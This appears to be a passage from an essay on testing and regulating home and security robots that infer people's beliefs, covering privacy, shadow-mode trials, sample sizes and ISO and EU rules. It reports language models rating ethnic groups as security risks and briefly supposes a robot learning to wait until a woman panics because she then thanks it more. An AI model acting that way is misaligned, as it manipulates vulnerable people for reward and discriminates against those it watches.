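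Processing the images on the robot and keeping only the positions of people's joints would prevent a thief from stealing pictures of a woman in the bath. But joint positions still show that she got up at three, how long she spent in the toilet and how unsteadily she walked back. They also leave out details the robot needs. For example, they would show a visitor carrying something long into the hall, but not whether it was a stick or an umbrella.

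On-device processing also doesn't protect privacy from people who have legitimate access to the robot. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, discuss tensions between older people, relatives and professional carers when a care robot acts as a monitor. A daughter could learn whether her mother has been drinking by asking the robot. Processing data on the device also doesn't mean that a visitor has agreed to be monitored. And a model small enough to run on the robot is not necessarily fairer, since Mistral 7B ran locally and still produced discriminatory output.

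Older people want to be able to switch such technology off, limit the data it collects and keep it out of certain spaces, according to *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*. Each of these choices leaves gaps in the robot's information. If it was off when the visitor moved the stick, it will be as wrong as the woman about where the stick is. It should at least record that it was off, so that it checks the door again before assuming that nothing has moved. People should be free to spend an evening unwatched, even if the robot is less helpful as a result.

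### When the prediction is aimed at the person

Security robots use inferred intentions against the people they observe. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a pilot project in Seoul in which a robot called OFRO patrolled school playgrounds to watch for potential paedophiles. It alerted teachers when it detected anyone over a certain height, but height alone cannot distinguish a potential paedophile from a parent, caretaker or teacher.

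A language model would have more information to use, but it might still not judge people by their intentions. When Azeem and colleagues asked the models to rate people's security risk, Mistral gave a probability of at least 70% to "high" for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. GPT-3.5 gave most groups a probability near zero but gave Iraqis about 50%. Three of the four chatbots also rated it feasible to sort people entering a building into criminals and others. The researchers consider this impossible because a person's appearance doesn't show whether a court has convicted them.

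Feedback can make a false suspicion worse. A care robot that offers the wrong kind of help can learn from the woman's answer when she says so. But when a security robot suspects an innocent man, his denial is what a guilty man would also say, and walking away may look like confirmation. Street cites evidence that people are more likely to judge an action deliberate if they think its result is morally wrong, and warns that language models might do the same. As with falls, most alarms about a rare crime will also be false.

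Human guards also routinely act on suspicion and have prejudices, but a guard can explain what made him suspicious, and someone can hold him responsible for acting on it. A security robot could instead report what it observed, such as a man climbing over the fence at midnight, and leave the judgement about his intentions to a person who can go and ask him.

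## Testing and approving such a robot for use among people

Before a robot brings an 80-year-old her walking stick at three in the morning, somebody should check that the robot prevents more harm than it causes. This is unusually difficult because, when the robot steps in and no accident follows, testers can't observe whether one would have happened without it.

### Why a prevented fall leaves no evidence

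In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 night walks would end in a fall without a robot, and the alarm goes off on 585 walks, including 90 of those 100. If the robot then acts and prevents 60% of the 90 falls, the records will show 585 alarms, 36 of them followed by a fall. The other 549 are 495 false alarms and 54 prevented falls, which look the same in the records.

A useless robot that raises 585 alarms at random and helps nobody would look safer than the good robot by this measure, because only about six of its alarms would be followed by a fall. The total number of falls would be 46 with the good robot and 100 with the useless one, but evaluators could use that total to judge a robot only if they knew how many falls there would have been without one.

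The same gap can spoil training. A developer who retrains the robot on its own records will teach it that people who get up without their stick rarely fall, when in fact the robot's help kept them from falling.

### Shadow mode

One way to test such a robot is shadow mode, in which it records what it would have done without doing it. For example, when a woman gets up without her walking stick, the robot logs "would have told her where the stick is, fall risk 15%" and does nothing else. Because the robot doesn't affect what happens next, developers can compare its predictions with what happened and count the missed falls and false alarms.

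In shadow mode, a researcher could also check whether the robot judged the woman's beliefs correctly by phoning her in the morning and asking where she thought her stick was when she got up. Her answer would be imperfect evidence, because by then she will have found the stick in the hall and may believe she knew all along that it was there.

Testing a robot in shadow mode can't show how people react to its actions, because it takes none. A robot with an excellent record in shadow mode might still frighten people as soon as it speaks. The test must also include many falls to measure what share of them the robot would predict. If only one walk in 1,000 ended in a fall, 10,000 walks would include about ten, and a robot that predicted nine of them could have a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

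Letting a robot predict a fall and do nothing is also an ethical problem. Developers could have it call a carer whenever the risk is very high, but then the evidence would exclude the most dangerous walks. Shadow mode is easiest to defend in homes that would not otherwise have had a robot, where the residents have agreed to be watched and keep their existing help.

After shadow mode, developers can let the robot choose at random between two acceptable actions, such as switching on a lamp, or switching it on and telling the person where their walking stick is. They can then compare the number of falls after each action to see which works better, without denying anyone help.

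### Replay, simulation and staged trials

In replay, developers feed recorded scenes to the robot's software as if they were happening live. Replay takes little effort and is exactly repeatable, so it suits comparisons between two versions. The software must receive each frame at its original time, or a model that is too slow for live use will seem fast enough. A replay is reliable only until the new version would act differently from the robot in the recording, because the recorded people can't react to the change. If the new version says "wait", for example, the woman in the recording will keep walking even if she would have stopped in real life.

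Developers can simulate people who respond to a robot, and can have them fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulation is therefore good for finding failures in rare situations. But it gives poor estimates of how often those failures will happen in real homes, because simulated people react the way somebody assumed they would. The simulator for Zapata and colleagues' caregiving robot included nobody who could be startled, but the robot surprised real people as they walked.

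Staged trials put real people in a mock bedroom, perhaps with a harness and soft floors. Their great advantage is that the experimenter decides who sees the stick move, as in a false-belief test, and so has independent evidence of what each person believes. However, the volunteers are awake and expecting a robot. Danger is also far more common than at home, so the robot's alarms look more accurate than they will be in use.

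A demonstration is weaker evidence than any of these. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. He reports that Erikk Cass of the company iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from every failure.

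The four methods work best in this order. Simulation and replay can rule out bad versions cheaply, staged trials can show how people react, and shadow mode can measure how often the alarm is right in ordinary homes. It makes sense to let the robot act only after these tests, in a trial large enough to detect rare harm.

### How many nights a trial needs

Suppose the robot causes harm on a fraction p of walks. If the walks are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n walks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a harmless trial would happen only 5% of the time:

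(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

To show that harmful events occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 walks, developers need 30,000 walks without one. With two walks a night in each home, that takes 150 nights in 100 homes.

A single harmful event raises the number of walks needed to about 47,000, or 237 nights. The trial is therefore hard to pass even for a good robot. One that causes harm on 1 walk in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 walks without a harmful event. A robot that causes harm at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

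A harm rate limit of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially strict. If 10,000 homes had such a robot, the robots would together cause harm about twice a night.

The calculation also overstates the evidence for the robot's safety, because 300 walks in one home are not 300 independent tests. If the robot is dangerous only in homes with a certain kind of rug, testing longer in homes without that rug won't reveal the danger. If we count homes instead of walks, 100 homes without harm show only that the robot is dangerous in fewer than about 3% of homes. Testing in 300 homes for 50 nights would therefore be better than testing in 100 homes for 150 nights, although a short trial would miss harm that builds up slowly, such as lost strength.

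Most of the walks also don't test the robot's actions. If it intervenes on 585 walks in every 10,000, a trial of 30,000 walks includes about 1,755 interventions, so the rate of harm per intervention could still be as high as 1 in 585.

These numbers help to interpret a claim in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that humanoid makers know of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots. That is good news, but it is little evidence about the risk in a home unless someone also counts the hours that humanoids have spent close to people. Most humanoids have also worked in places very unlike a home.

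### What a software update does to the result

A trial tests one version of the robot, and a new vision-language model (VLM) may make a mistake that the old one never made, even if it is better on average. If the manufacturer replaces the VLM halfway through the trial, neither version completes 30,000 walks. A company that updated its model every 30 nights would collect only 6,000 walks per version in the same 100 homes, enough for a bound of 1 in 2,000.

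After an update, developers can keep some of the earlier test evidence by replaying recorded walks through the new version. If it makes a different decision on 600 of 30,000 recorded walks, people can review those 600, and the old results remain relevant to the other 29,400. Replay doesn't cover situations that nobody has recorded, so a large update should still go back into shadow mode.

The robot's maker also has to know when the vision-language model (VLM) changes. If the VLM runs in the cloud, its supplier could update it without touching the robot, so the maker should insist on a fixed version. Putting a safety function on separate hardware makes updates easier to handle, since changing the VLM doesn't invalidate the tests of a protective stop that doesn't depend on it.

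Suppliers leave much of the testing and approval to others. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its models are designed to stop work when they detect someone entering the robot's operating area, but this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and makes customers responsible for using them safely. Its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help, can show that the planner is promising, but not that a particular robot is safe when using it.

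### What an assessor should ask for

A single overall success rate would hide most of the problems that this kind of robot can have. An assessor should ask the manufacturer for at least the following:

- False alarms and missed needs, counted separately for each group of people the robot will live with, including wheelchair users, blind people and people with dementia. If only five of the 100 homes have a wheelchair user, the trial says very little about wheelchair users.
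- Calibration, which is how well the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it was 90% sure of what someone believed on 200 occasions, it should have been right on about 180 of them. If it was right on 140, any decision rule that uses its probabilities will act too readily.
- Reaction time from the event to the robot's first useful action, including the slowest 1% of cases. An average of two seconds is no help on a night when the answer takes nine.
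- Refusals respected, with the delay before the robot stopped. The tests should include people who push the robot away, turn their back or speak unclearly, since a robot that obeys only the word "no" will ignore some of the people least able to resist it.
- Logs of inferred mental states, with the evidence, the probability, the action and the software version. An entry might read "she thinks stick is by door, 0.92; asleep when visitor moved it".

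With the logs, an investigator can tell whether the robot misidentified an umbrella, misjudged what the woman knew or chose a bad action. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes an imaginary case without such logs, in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

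A VLM's logged explanation may not describe what led to its answer, so assessors should also replay the scene with one fact changed, such as whether the woman was asleep, and see whether the robot decides differently. The logs also contain private information about the woman, so she should be able to read them, and the robot should delete most entries quickly unless there has been an incident.

### Which safety standard applies

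Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but manufacturers use them to show that they have met the law. The standard that applies depends on where the robot works and what it does, and no single standard fully covers a household robot that acts without being asked.

ISO 10218 is a safety standard for industrial robots and contains the formula for how far a robot must stay from people. The 2025 revision, the first since 2011, added explicit requirements on functional safety and cybersecurity, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. The part for robot manufacturers doesn't cover household robots (ISO, 2025).

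The standard that most closely fits the woman's robot is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. The revision excludes medical applications, so a manufacturer that sells its robot as a treatment for people at risk of falling may need to follow a different standard. In September 2026 the revision was in final approval but not yet published, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide prepared for Robot Magazine.

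Robots that fall over without power need different rules. According to a proposal circulated by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes.

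Another ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, including robots used around people of any age or ability. In April 2026 it was still a working draft. A further standard sets out tests for walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). Those tests help assess whether a robot can reach the woman, but they don't cover its decision to go to her.

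Researchers aren't keeping up with the standards that do exist. Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety lag in adopting them.

### The EU's rules from January 2027

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, before the relevant standards will be ready. According to the guide that Le Fil Robotique summarises, none of the five ISO texts it covers on humanoids and legged robots had been published.

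The regulation exempts household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws, so the maker of a home robot first has to establish whether the regulation applies. If it does, Annex III comes closer to the subject of theory of mind than any of the standards. Under the annex, machinery that keeps learning and works with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately, including through words and gestures, and communicate what it is going to do and why. It must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year.

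An outside body must assess some products before sale. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A vision-language model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory may not count as self-evolving, although the robot poses the same risk to people around it.

The AI Act originally added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The AI Act's high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses it lists, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

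Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that Parliament had wanted to exempt several industries from the AI Act, and that the dispute nearly ended the negotiations. Critics and supporters still disagree about the result. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Social Europe calls the wait a "two-year limbo", because voluntary standards can't create protections in the meantime that the law doesn't guarantee. The French body Eurogip points out that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements remain in force throughout. Those requirements cover a robot that hits someone much better than one that misunderstands her, so the critics are right that the delay matters for robots that model people's minds.

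How a manufacturer describes its robot may also affect which rules apply. Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for convenience or user assistance and has no bearing on safety. A company could sell the same robot to "fetch things" or to "prevent falls". If it mistakes an umbrella for the stick and sends the woman into a dark hall, she is in danger however the robot was marketed, so regulators should treat its advice as safety-related in both cases.

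The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before sale, under a plan agreed with a national authority. The conditions it carries over from the AI Act include informed consent and a limit of six months, which is long enough for a trial of 150 nights. The company can extend the limit by another six months.

### Manipulation, emotions and liability

The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A robot might break either rule if it learned to wait until the woman panicked because she then thanked it more. But someone would have to discover the pattern and show that it was likely to do significant harm.

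A third ban covers inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A factory robot may therefore work out that a worker hasn't seen its arm, because that concerns his beliefs, but it may not work out whether he is bored. In a care home, the ban protects the nurses because they work there, but it apparently doesn't protect the residents.

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and its definition of the term includes inferring intentions from biometric data such as facial images. A robot that predicts where a woman is going from her face could fall under it, while one that relies on the position of her walking stick probably would not. The definition depends on the kind of data used, regardless of how much harm a wrong inference could do.

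The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers injuries caused by defective robots placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep logs. The directive works better for harm the robot caused than for harm it failed to prevent, because someone who fell would still have to show that a robot without the defect would have prevented the fall.

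### Rules in the US, the UK, Japan and China

None of these countries appears to have a law aimed at robots that act on what they infer about people. In the United States, ANSI describes a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots that covers everything from their design to the duties of the companies that use them. Household robots generally need no approval before sale, and the consumer safety regulator acts mainly afterwards, through recalls. Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, an approach that would suit her company.

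Great Britain's 2008 machinery regulations follow the directive that the EU is replacing. Japan has adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard, so a robot tested against that standard for the European market should need little redesign for Japan.

China has gone furthest with standards specifically for humanoids. More than 120 institutions and companies helped write its national system, which covers everything from limbs to applications and has a separate part on safety and ethics, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Tests of how robots treat people could fit naturally in that part, but it may not contain any.

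### Whether the robot read the person correctly

A robot could meet all these standards and still be wrong most of the time about what people believe and want, because the standards deal with contact, falls and reliable stopping. The EU's requirement to respond to people appropriately comes closest to addressing this, but it includes no test of whether the robot understood them.

Results alone are not enough to judge such a robot, because they don't show which of its interventions were needed. A regulator might argue that it should still judge results rather than reasoning, which is sensible for most machines, and that nobody tests human carers on how well they read minds. But a robot that brings a walking stick whenever anyone gets up would do well in a home where people often lose things and become a nuisance, or a danger, in another.

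A usable test could adapt the false-belief experiment. The participant would see somebody move the stick in 100 staged scenes and miss the move in another 100. Before she reaches for the stick, the robot would state where she believes it is, and in a random half of the scenes the experimenter would stop her and ask where she thinks it is. A robot that always assumed a false belief would be right in every scene where she missed the move and wrong in all the others, so the two sets should be scored separately. Testers would then repeat the scenes in poor light and with each group of people on the assessor's list.

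Such a test would take far less work than 30,000 night walks. It couldn't show that the robot is safe, but failing it would be reason enough not to let the robot act on its guesses about people in their bedrooms.
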